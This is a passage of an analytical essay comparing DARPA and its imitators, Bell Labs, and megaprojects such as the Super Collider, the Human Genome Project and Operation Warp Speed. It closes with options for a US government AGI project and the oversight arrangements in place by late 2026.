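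Other parts did better. The Navy's Pacific Fleet used planning software from the battle management project. DARPA made speech researchers test their systems on the same recordings to make the results comparable, and accuracy improved steadily. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jacob Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply. He compared the agency to a swimmer heading for a distant goal whatever the current, and thought it should wait for a wave, as a surfer does. The money moved toward parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors.

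*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the book, concludes much as Schwartz does that the results were mixed, perhaps because it was too early for many of the goals. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI, and he wonders what the money might have done for networking. The comparison understates the funding behind the web, which ran on an internet that DARPA had spent years paying for. Berners-Lee also had a salary from CERN, the European physics laboratory.

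### Where the model fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe the ARPA model as a flexible organization whose program directors have the authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They argue that the model suits cases where three conditions hold. The sponsor needs a mission, so that managers can tell which results matter. The technology should be at the bottom of its S-curve, where progress is still slow but could soon speed up. And the existing system for developing ideas should be working badly, for instance because researchers are scattered across separate fields or companies cannot profit from the early work.

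Computing in 1962 met all three conditions. Universities had few computer science departments, and manufacturers were selling batch-processing machines. Strategic Computing had a mission, but its planners had to give dates for advances in vision and reasoning, and nobody could know how soon rapid progress would begin. Companies now spend enormous sums on more capable AI models, so a government would have trouble finding neglected research there. It could more easily find some in areas that few customers pay for, such as proving that an AI system will stay within set limits.

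These conditions come largely from studies of agencies that people admire, and DARPA's reputation depends on its successes. If an agency started about 50 programs a year for sixty years, and only one in 100 produced something as important as the ARPANET, it could list about 30 triumphs, however badly the other 2,970 programs turned out. Such a list cannot show whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. But a low success rate doesn't make the agency a failure, since a few very large gains could cover the cost of everything else.

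If a newer agency runs 15 programs, each with a 1 percent chance of such a triumph, its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14 percent, by the formula for parallel development. An agency as good as DARPA would therefore probably have no comparable success after its first 15 programs.

### What the copies have shown

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, offers better evidence than DARPA because it has kept records of the applicants it rejected. Since 2009 it has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). Those projects led to at least 173 companies, which raised another $15.2 billion from private equity investors. A National Academies evaluation published in August 2026 found that companies with awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than companies ARPA-E had rejected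 (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*).

That comparison is fairer than a list of successes, but it still favors the agency because program directors picked the applicants they expected to do well. Part of the gap may reflect their skill at choosing companies and not the effect of the money. An earlier study in *Nature Energy* by Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared start-ups funded in 2010 with similar clean-energy start-ups. The funded companies patented at about twice the rate but had no clear advantage in business results. When the National Academies first reviewed the agency, in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), they called a full comparison of benefits and costs "infeasible with currently available data".

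Energy companies also lack the military buyer that DARPA's contractors can hope for. Grist reported that Fervo, a geothermal company with ARPA-E support, went public in 2026 and is selling power for Google's data centers in Nevada. Natron, which developed sodium-ion batteries with an ARPA-E grant, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors for it and shut down the next year. The 2026 evaluation recommended tripling funding for the program that helps earlier winners reach commercial scale, from about $40 million to $120 million a year, and publishing more of what the agency learns from failed projects.

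The evaluators noticed that ARPA-E has shifted toward hiring program directors who are late in their careers or come from national laboratories, and away from those with experience only in industry. A large majority of its current program directors have never worked at a start-up. Because program directors have so much power under this model, a gradual change in hiring could alter the agency even if its rules stay the same.

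Congress created ARPA-H, a health research agency, in 2022. A year earlier, The Cancer Letter published *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. Lander, President Biden's science adviser, wanted managers who could start and stop projects at a moment's notice. The agency struggled to recruit them, and by late 2024 only 66 of its 118 staff were scientific, according to GAO's *Strategic Workforce Planning Needed to Address Recruitment and Hiring Challenges at ARPA-H* (2024). Its ambitious programs include devices to restore hearing and tissue grafts for damaged brains, according to Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026). The graft program started only in June 2026, and medical products usually need years of trials, so it is too early to judge the programs.

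ARPA-H may also be ending programs for reasons that have little to do with their results. *ARPA-H Holds $1.5 Billion Budget, Bets Big on AI and Longevity* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the agency laid off at least 15 people in February 2026 and terminated several programs, including ones on hospital cybersecurity and medical imaging, while work that matched the administration's health priorities grew. The article appeared on a commercial grants site and needs confirmation from a stronger source. The freedom to cancel programs quickly protects DARPA from its own mistakes, but if the report is right, it also makes it easy for a new government to change an agency's agenda.

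Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is the most recent copy of DARPA. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows 86 staff, 15 programs, funding agreements worth £514.1 million in force, and spending of £152.3 million for the year, five times as much as the year before. The agency spent about £32 million less than its authorized limit because it adjusts funding as results come in and does not try to use up its budget. It doubled its investment in cheaper computing for AI. It also changed part of Safeguarded AI, a program to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems, because the technology was moving so quickly. Work on one planned program has stopped while its director is on extended leave, which illustrates the risk of relying on individuals.

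ARIA's results so far are mostly intermediate, such as 26 new companies that have together raised a little over £7.5 million. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who came from DARPA, told a House of Lords committee in September 2026 that it "still has to prove its existence" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). Paul Drayson, a former science minister, worried that the American firms ARIA pays to help commercialize its research would move the best of it abroad. The agency's chair, Matt Clifford, had resigned before the hearing, after critics objected to his taking a senior job at the AI company Anthropic. An agency that recruits people with current industry experience will keep facing conflicts like this one.

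### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

Bell Labs, founded in 1925, had a more reliable income than any DARPA contractor. AT&T held a legal monopoly over most American telephone service, and regulators let it recover its costs through telephone rates. The local companies it owned paid it a small percentage of their revenue for research and other services, so most subscribers helped fund physics research. AT&T also expected to own the same network decades later, so it could wait for results.

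The telephone network kept producing problems worth studying. Vacuum tubes burned out, mechanical switches wore out, and calls faded over long distances. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a faint noise in an antenna built for satellite communication, and it turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. Only about a tenth of the Bell Labs staff did research of this kind. The rest developed equipment for Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, to produce.

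In 1945 Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Labs, set up a group of physicists, chemists and engineers to study semiconductors, materials whose ability to carry current can be controlled. He hoped to replace the telephone network's vacuum tubes and mechanical switches. William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, tried and failed to control the current with an external electric field. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. In December 1947 he and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts, a tiny fraction of a millimeter apart, onto a germanium crystal. A small signal at one contact produced a larger one at the other, so the device could amplify as a vacuum tube did, but without a heated filament.

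The first transistors were noisy, and no two behaved quite alike. Shockley designed a layered version that promised to be more reliable but needed extremely pure crystals. Gordon Teal worked out how to grow large single crystals, at first with little encouragement from his managers, and William Pfann found a way to purify germanium by moving a molten zone along a bar of it. Western Electric started production in 1951. The armed services soon paid for roughly half of the development work.

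AT&T then licensed the transistor widely. About 40 companies paid $25,000 each, credited against future royalties, to send engineers to an eight-day course in April 1952 and a tour of the factory. One of them, Texas Instruments, hired Teal and sold the first commercial silicon transistor in 1954. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that use of the transistor spread dramatically after the licensing began, and that both the courses and the licenses mattered. Shockley left to start his own company in California. Eight of his employees soon quit and founded Fairchild, which made the chips for Apollo's guidance computer.

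Bell Labs is also remembered more for its successes than its failures. AT&T spent heavily, by some accounts around $500 million, on the Picturephone, a video telephone it launched in 1970, but almost nobody bought it. Bell Labs engineers also spent years on hollow metal tubes for carrying calls at very high frequencies, until optical fiber made the tubes unnecessary.

### The 1956 decree

AT&T had a legal reason to share its technology. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, arguing that the arrangement shut out other manufacturers. The January 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required the company to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, free of charge, and to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and government work. Because of that last restriction, AT&T also later licensed Unix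 cheaply to universities instead of selling it as an ordinary product.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors used Bell's patents by counting the later patents that cited them. They compared this count with citations to other companies' patents that matched Bell's exactly on characteristics such as age and field. Patents usually attract fewer citations as they get older, so the matched group shows how much decline to expect. For example, if both groups started at 1.0 citation a year, and Bell's patents fell to 0.90 while the matched ones fell to 0.77, Bell's patents would have 17 percent more citations than expected, despite the decline.

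The gain was 17 percent in the study's 2017 working paper. It came mainly from young and small companies, and only in fields outside telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so an outsider with a free license had almost nobody to sell to. Citations are an imperfect measure, since an inventor can use an idea without citing it, but this could explain the pattern only if citations were flawed in a different way in telecommunications than elsewhere.

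### The breakup and the decline

The government sued again in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms free to buy equipment from anyone. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, find that patenting by American inventors in telecommunications increased by 19 percent after the breakup, and that companies unconnected to the Bell System produced the increase. Bell's successors patented less than before, but the number of their top inventions did not fall.

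The estimate depends on how telecommunications would have developed without the breakup. Optical fiber, mobile telephones and cheap microchips were all arriving in the 1980s, and they could have raised patenting in this field more than in others. Patents are also a poor measure of research like that of Penzias and Wilson. Even so, the two studies are consistent. Free patents helped outsiders only where they could reach customers, and invention in telecommunications picked up after the breakup let them reach customers there too. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the researchers still warn that breakups can be enormously costly and make sense only if no cheaper measure would bring the same benefits.

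Bell Labs declined slowly. In 1985, after the breakup, Steven Chu did the work there on cooling atoms with lasers that later won him a Nobel Prize. But AT&T now had to compete for long-distance customers, and regulated local telephone bills no longer paid for research. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent. Lucent nearly collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The combined company withdrew from basic physics in 2008. Nokia has owned the laboratory since 2016.

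The breakup of AT&T cannot fully explain the cuts at Bell Labs, because RCA, Xerox and IBM also cut back their central research laboratories between the 1980s and the early 2000s without being broken up. Competition made it harder for all of them to keep the benefits of research that might take twenty years to become profitable. Universities had also grown with federal money, so companies could use basic science without doing it themselves.

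### Whether AI companies are the new Bell Labs

Google in the 2010s came closest to the Bell Labs model. Revenue from its dominance in search advertising paid for large research groups with considerable freedom, and its services gave them problems to work on, such as translation. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released a successful public chatbot before Google did, much as Texas Instruments had got ahead using Bell's transistor.

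The leading AI companies still partly resemble the Bell System. They do their research, build their products and run the service within one organization, so a researcher can quickly learn how a model fails in use. But no regulator guarantees their income. They compete with one another on each new model, and OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors. These pressures favor research that will pay off within a few years, and they favor secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. AT&T had much less to lose from openness because it had no rivals for most of its customers and, after 1956, could not enter most other markets.

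Courts are already considering remedies like those imposed on AT&T. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly declined to break the company up, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. A decree on the 1956 model would be harder to apply to AI. Patents are published, so the government only had to remove the legal barrier to using AT&T's inventions. AI companies keep their most valuable methods and their model weights secret, so officials would have to force them to hand these over and then decide who could safely receive them.

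## Why some large projects fail and others finish

DARPA can end a weak program after one failed test and lose little. The sponsor of a megaproject usually commits billions of dollars to a single plan, so it has more reason to ask how earlier projects turned out.

### How often projects meet their targets

In 2014 Flyvbjerg, then a professor of project management at Oxford, estimated that about one in ten megaprojects met its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits. He multiplied these figures and concluded that one project in a thousand met all three targets. That calculation assumes the targets are unrelated, but late projects usually cost more.

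His database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), his co-author says that slightly under half came in on budget, 8.5 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered their benefits. That last figure is one in 200, which is still poor but five times better than one in a thousand. Private companies do no better than governments, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023).

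The average cost overrun in the database is 62 percent, but a few projects do far worse. Among IT projects, 18 percent overran by more than half, and the average overrun in that group was 447 percent. If a sponsor started 100 IT projects at $1 billion each, those 18 would exceed their budgets by about $80 billion in total.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) describes how its authors had earlier collected data on 2,062 projects. No agency collects such figures, so they searched accounts, audits, questionnaires and other studies one project at a time, and kept only what documents could support. They compared the final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. For benefits, they mostly compared first-year use with the forecast. On average, roads cost 24 percent more than estimated, rail lines 40 percent more and dams 85 percent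 more, and rail lines carried a third fewer passengers than forecast. Only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits. In about 80 percent of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

The set contains bridges, buildings, bus lines, dams, power plants, railways, roads and tunnels, but no weapons or research programs. Measured by cost overrun, the Manhattan Project did badly. Its leaders gave Roosevelt an itemized estimate of about half a billion dollars in December 1942 and had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, an overrun of nearly 280 percent. Few people call it a failure for that reason, because Roosevelt wanted a bomb at almost any price. Overruns matter most when the sponsor would have spent the money on something else had it known the true cost.

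### Why the estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg blames optimism, which leads planners to underestimate difficulties, and deception by promoters, who understate costs to get projects approved. He quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who advised promoters to "start digging a hole and make it so big, there's no alternative" to paying. When governments use these estimates to choose among proposals, they tend to pick the ones with the most misleading estimates.

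The engineering scholars Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed this explanation in 2018. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports their view that costs grow mainly because a project's scope changes as people learn what it requires. They called the choice between error and lying a false one, and objected that Flyvbjerg's original 258 transport projects were not a representative sample. They preferred to measure overruns from the signing of the contract, by which time much of the cost growth has already happened. They cited an Australian study in which 66 percent of 836 projects met or beat their budgets.

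Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They agree that the sample is unrepresentative but argue that it makes projects look better than they are, since managers of bad ones tend to withhold their records. They measure overruns from the decision to build because they want to know whether officials had good information when they decided. They point out that the Australian researchers had no early cost data for 68 percent of projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early on. Among 51 projects that the same researchers checked by hand, 65 percent overran. Flyvbjerg accepts that scope changes raise costs, but thinks the root cause is that planners keep failing to allow for them.

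The evidence that overruns are common is much stronger than the evidence about what causes them. Even honest estimates can lead to overruns. Suppose ten cities each propose a tunnel that will really cost $100 million, and their engineers estimate anything from $80 million to $120 million. If the government funds the tunnel with the lowest estimate, $80 million, the project will overrun by 25 percent even though the estimates were right on average. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this kind of selection may affect their data. Outsiders cannot easily recheck the figures because many sources supply them only under non-disclosure agreements. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) attributes the case that optimism causes overruns to flaws in method.

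In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them, so ignorance helps useful projects get started. He based this on about 11 projects. The 80 percent figure is evidence against his theory for roads and railways, but the theory describes research projects better. The Oak Ridge uranium plants, for example, ended up running in series, which nobody had planned in 1942.

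Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting. The planner collects similar finished projects and adds enough to the budget to cover the overruns on a chosen share of them, perhaps 80 percent if the sponsor is cautious. James Webb, who ran NASA in the 1960s, added a similar margin by judgment. His engineers put the Moon landing at $10 billion to $12 billion, and he told Congress about $20 billion, close to Dreier's figure for the direct cost. For an AGI project, the method lacks direct comparisons because no such project has been finished.

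### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a 54-mile ring of magnets under farmland south of Dallas. It would have smashed protons together at 40 trillion electron volts, about twenty times the energy of the best existing machine, mainly to find the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in the 1960s. The project had a ten-year schedule ending in 1999.

The Department of Energy's cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) found that the 1991 estimate left out $1.2 billion that the department expected others to pay. Limits on annual funding would add another $1.6 billion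 to $2.4 billion, bringing the total to between $11.05 billion and $11.85 billion. The contractor's own papers listed a further $2 billion of possible increases, with over 80 percent of the work still to do.

The government caused some of this. The Clinton administration cut the yearly budget and stretched out construction. Slowing a project down in response to overruns makes them larger, because the staff must be paid for longer. AIP quotes the auditors' warning that if the budget limits continued, "the project may never be completed".

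A consortium of universities ran the laboratory, and Energy Department officials, some with a background in weapons programs, supervised it closely. In 1992 GAO criticized the project for lacking a working system to track cost and schedule. The department answered that the auditors were relying on old information, but in May 1993 GAO found that the contractor still had no such system. At an American Physical Society discussion, one speaker recalled that the manager in charge of the magnet team had no experience with magnets or very low temperatures, and that middle managers changed too often. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, concludes that the project was beyond the management capacity of American high-energy physicists and thinks they could have built a smaller collider much more easily. On the Manhattan Project, Groves had made up for the same lack of management capacity by hiring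 DuPont.

The coalition behind the collider was weak. Physicists in other fields told Congress that the project would take money from their work. About half the states had competed for the site, and most lost interest once Texas won. Congress also expected other countries to contribute at least $1 billion, but they offered little. According to a historical research project summarized on Grantome, the United States had planned the machine alone and then asked others to help pay, at a time when other countries expected to be equal partners.

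Sunk costs protect a project only if enough people in power would be embarrassed or hurt by its end. In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep funding the collider as the investment grew. Flyvbjerg likewise describes megaprojects as easy to begin and hard to stop. But in October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 against further funding, and Congress ended the project after spending about $2 billion.

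The space station had also overrun its budget and lost its Cold War purpose, yet it survived a House vote that June by 216 to 215. It had contractors in many states and signed agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada, and Russia was about to join. The vote was so close that the comparison is weak evidence of which advantage mattered.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, found the Higgs boson in 2012 with a less powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider. It built the collider in an existing tunnel, and its member states paid yearly contributions under a treaty. CERN also overran its budget, but it could borrow and take longer because no single parliament voted on the project each year.

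### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over fifteen years reading the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. As with the collider, some scientists feared it would take money from their own grants. But the money went to many laboratories, and each batch of results was useful before the project was finished, while a collider produces no results until its ring is complete.

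The project also started without the technology to finish. *The Science of Moonshots*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that existing sequencing methods could not reach the required scale, so the first goal was to pay for better ones. Sequencing cost roughly $10 a base in 1990, or $30 billion for the genome's three billion bases. By late 2002 the project's centers were doing it for less than 9 cents a base, or about $270 million in total. Managers could track this cost and the number of bases finished every year. When the first director, James Watson, resigned in 1992, his successor, Francis Collins, revised the five-year plan and kept going.

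In February 1996 the heads of the main sequencing centers met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of DNA sequence on the internet, ideally within 24 hours, and not to seek patents on them. Biologists normally kept data until they had published, which could take years. Daily release let everyone use the results at once, and it let the centers see which regions others had covered.

A private rival later took advantage of this. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the parent company of the leading maker of sequencing machines announced that a new firm, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. The public project planned to finish in 2005.

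The public centers first broke the DNA into large pieces whose positions they knew, then cut up and sequenced each piece. Venter proposed to shred the whole genome at once, sequence millions of random fragments and have computers find where they overlapped. This skipped the slow mapping stage, but human DNA contains many near-identical repeats, so a computer could easily join the wrong fragments. Celera could download the public data each day to help, but the public centers could not use Celera's data.

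Collins and his British partners changed their plan within months. They put most of the money into five large centers and decided to produce a rough draft first and fill the gaps later. The Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for sequencing near Cambridge, sharply increased its funding. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced at the White House, with Collins and Venter beside him, that both teams had a draft, though neither had finished. An Energy Department official had arranged the truce between them. Scientists on the public project later argued that Celera's draft depended heavily on their data, which Celera disputed.

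The Human Genome Project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule. Its scientists had defined "complete" to allow one error in 10,000 bases and to leave out the roughly 8 percent of the genome that no available method could read. Researchers did not fill in most of the rest until 2022. The measurable target let the project stop at a sensible point instead of trying to sequence the hardest part.

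### What Celera's ownership cost

Celera sold access to its data and restricted what users could do with it. Genes that Celera sequenced first stayed under its control for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. The economist Heidi Williams used this temporary control to measure how ownership affects later research. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that because the two teams worked differently, each sequenced some genes before the other, so she could compare the two groups of genes.

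Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's control of its genes reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30 percent. The gap persisted after the genes became free to use. Gross found a similar lasting loss from secret wartime patents.

The estimate compares Celera's genes with what would have happened had they always been public. It does not count any benefit to the country if competition from Celera sped up the public project. It could also overstate the loss if the public centers had reached the more promising genes first. However, a government could have had the speed of a private rival without the restricted access by buying Celera's data and releasing it.

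### Nuclear aircraft, Fifth Generation and Concorde

Projects also fail because their sponsors chose the wrong product. From 1946 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. The shield to protect the crew was extremely heavy, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. Meanwhile, ordinary bombers began refueling in flight, and long-range missiles made a nuclear bomber less useful. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after about fifteen years and $1 billion. Nuclear power succeeded in Rickover's submarines because it removed their engines' need for surface air, a limit aircraft don't face.

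Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, which helped DARPA justify its own Strategic Computing program. Over ten years the project spent roughly $400 million on computers designed to reason by formal logic, with many processors working in parallel. Its engineers built such machines, but by 1992 ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted the project's machines. The ministry gave the software away. AI later advanced mainly through programs that learn from examples, which had not been the project's priority.

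Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for an estimated £150 million to £170 million. It cost over £1 billion. In 1964 a new British government wanted to withdraw, but the treaty had no exit clause and France could have sued. The aircraft worked well and flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. But it used a lot of fuel, and many countries would not accept its sonic boom over land. Airlines that had reserved delivery slots dropped out, and only the two countries' state-owned airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them.

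### Operation Warp Speed

The United States did much better with vaccines against Covid-19. In May 2020 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by its health and defense departments. Officials chose three ways of making a vaccine and backed two companies for each, so that the effort would not depend on any one method. For most of the companies, they paid for large trials and for factories that started production before the results were in. They also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Pfizer took no federal development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if its vaccine won approval.

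Regulators authorized vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna in December 2020 and a third from Johnson & Johnson in February 2021. Of the other three candidates, one reached Americans in 2022 and two never did. A sponsor that had backed only one of the six would have had about an even chance of a vaccine by early 2021.

The program drew on years of earlier research on related viruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule that both of the first vaccines used. Its main weakness was delivery. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. The government had planned research and production in detail but left much of the delivery to the states. A contractor's factory in Baltimore also ruined about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

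### Conditions for finishing

People who study these cases often name five conditions for success: a goal whose completion anyone can check, science that is already known, a single customer, a sponsor that tolerates high costs, and an end date. The ratings in the table are judgments.

| Project | Checkable end? | Known science? | Customer | Tolerance of cost | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
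| Manhattan | Yes | Partly | US Army | Very high | None fixed | Finished |
| Apollo | Yes | Mostly | NASA | High | 1969 | Finished |
| Human Genome | Yes | Yes, but poor tools | Any biologist | Little needed | 2005 | Finished early |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Mostly | US government | High | About January 2021 | Vaccines on time, delivery late |
| Super Collider | Yes | Mostly | Physicists | Low | 1999 | Canceled |
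| Nuclear aircraft | Yes | Partly | US Air Force | High until 1961 | None fixed | Canceled |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | No | None | Limited | 1992 | Finished, little used |
| Concorde | Yes | Mostly | Airlines | High | Slipped | Finished, few sold |

Being able to check whether a project has met its goal helps a sponsor to stop, but it does not make the goal reachable. The European Union's Human Brain Project set out to simulate an entire human brain on a computer, and ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion without doing so. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the failure to having a clear goal but no clear way to reach it.

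A project is less risky when the science is already understood, but this isn't essential. Groves took over the bomb project before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, and he compensated by funding several ways to produce fissile material. Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider even though its designers understood their machine far better than Groves understood the bomb.

The genome project had no single customer and did not need one because its results were free. Concorde struggled because the governments that paid for it were not the airlines that had to buy it and fly it at a profit. A project with one committed buyer avoids that risk, but the buyer can still be wrong about what it needs, as the Air Force was with the nuclear-powered bomber.

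Tolerating high costs gets projects finished, whether or not they are worth finishing. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450 percent over budget and works superbly, but the same tolerance kept Concorde going. A deadline alone doesn't determine whether a project succeeds. Apollo's deadline worked because Congress paid for most of the work early. The Superconducting Super Collider also had a deadline, but it became meaningless once the government cut the yearly budget. The Soviet bomb project missed its deadline by two years and still succeeded.

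Both canceled projects lost their main justification while their costs were still rising, the bomber because of missiles and the collider because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A lasting justification may be a sixth condition, but it too has an exception, since the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. Eight well-known cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions, so the list works better as a set of questions to ask before starting a project than as a formula.

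### The Moon and the ghetto

In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could put people on the Moon could not teach poor children in its cities to read well. His answer was partly political, because parents, teachers and taxpayers want different things from schools, whereas few people lost anything when NASA chose a flight plan. He also argued that engineers could test a rocket part and learn why it had failed, but nobody understood teaching well enough to explain why a method worked in one school and not in another.

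David Mowery, Nelson and Ben Martin made a similar argument about climate change in 2010. They rejected Manhattan and Apollo as models because cutting emissions needs many technologies, which millions of firms and households in many countries must choose to buy. They recommended spreading research across many organizations and giving as much attention to adoption as to invention.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato sees Apollo as a guide to solving such problems. She wants governments to set bold, measurable missions with deadlines, such as making a certain number of cities carbon-neutral by 2030, and to involve many industries. According to a summary by Esbri, a Swedish research institute on entrepreneurship, she also wants the public to share the profits as well as the risks.

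Her critics Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula think that such missions invite lobbying and that the case for them leaves out other uses for the money. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), they argue that economies depend on decentralized experiment, and that governments should set fair rules for entrepreneurs instead of running large missions. They also complain that few academics have studied how missions fail. The economist Michael Munger reviewed their book sympathetically in *Mission Preposterous* (2024).

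Mazzucato answers this criticism by arguing that a mission sets a direction and leaves the choice of solutions open, so many teams can try different ones and some can fail. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she also accepts Nelson's point that social problems are harder than a Moon landing, because they require changes in behavior and politics as well as technology. With those concessions, her position is not far from that of Mowery and his colleagues, and much less of it rests on Apollo. The two sides still disagree about whether officials can choose good directions and drop bad ones. Each supports its answer with cases it selected, so neither can show how often missions succeed.

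One of the critics' own cases, Sweden's Million Program, illustrates Nelson's point (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, 2023). In 1965 the state set out to build a million homes in ten years, and it built roughly that many. Some of the new estates later became poor and segregated, a problem that counting finished homes could not show.

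## A US government project to build AGI

Calls for the US government to take charge of AGI cover four arrangements. In a state laboratory, the government would own the computers, direct the researchers and keep the finished model, as it kept the bombs from Los Alamos. In a public-private partnership, companies would build the model under contract, and officials would set the goal and receive the result. Part ownership would leave the companies in charge of the work but give the public a share of their profits and perhaps some voting rights. Under private development with state oversight, companies would pay for their models and own them, and officials would test them and could order a halt.

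The best-known call for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), the commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was for Congress to set up and fund a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, that would race to build and acquire AGI. The plan is closer to a partnership than a state laboratory, because the measures the commission listed were multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Groves used the same two tools, but here they would go to companies that already exist.

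Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects a partnership. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture of the AI laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favor private development with more oversight.

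A 50 percent stake would bring the public half of any dividends. If the shares carried votes, the government could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. It would not get copies of the models or the power to stop a training run unless Congress added those rights. It would also have invested in companies it has to regulate, so a safety order that cut their value would cost the Treasury money.

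### What exists in December 2026

By early December 2026 the government had the beginnings of oversight but no project of its own to build AGI. The Genesis Mission comes closest in its rhetoric, since President Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project when he started it by executive order in November 2025. It aims to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can apply advanced AI to problems such as fusion and new materials, but it does not aim to build AGI.

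On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor. The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard test. Trump also signed an order that day giving officials until 28 November to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence".

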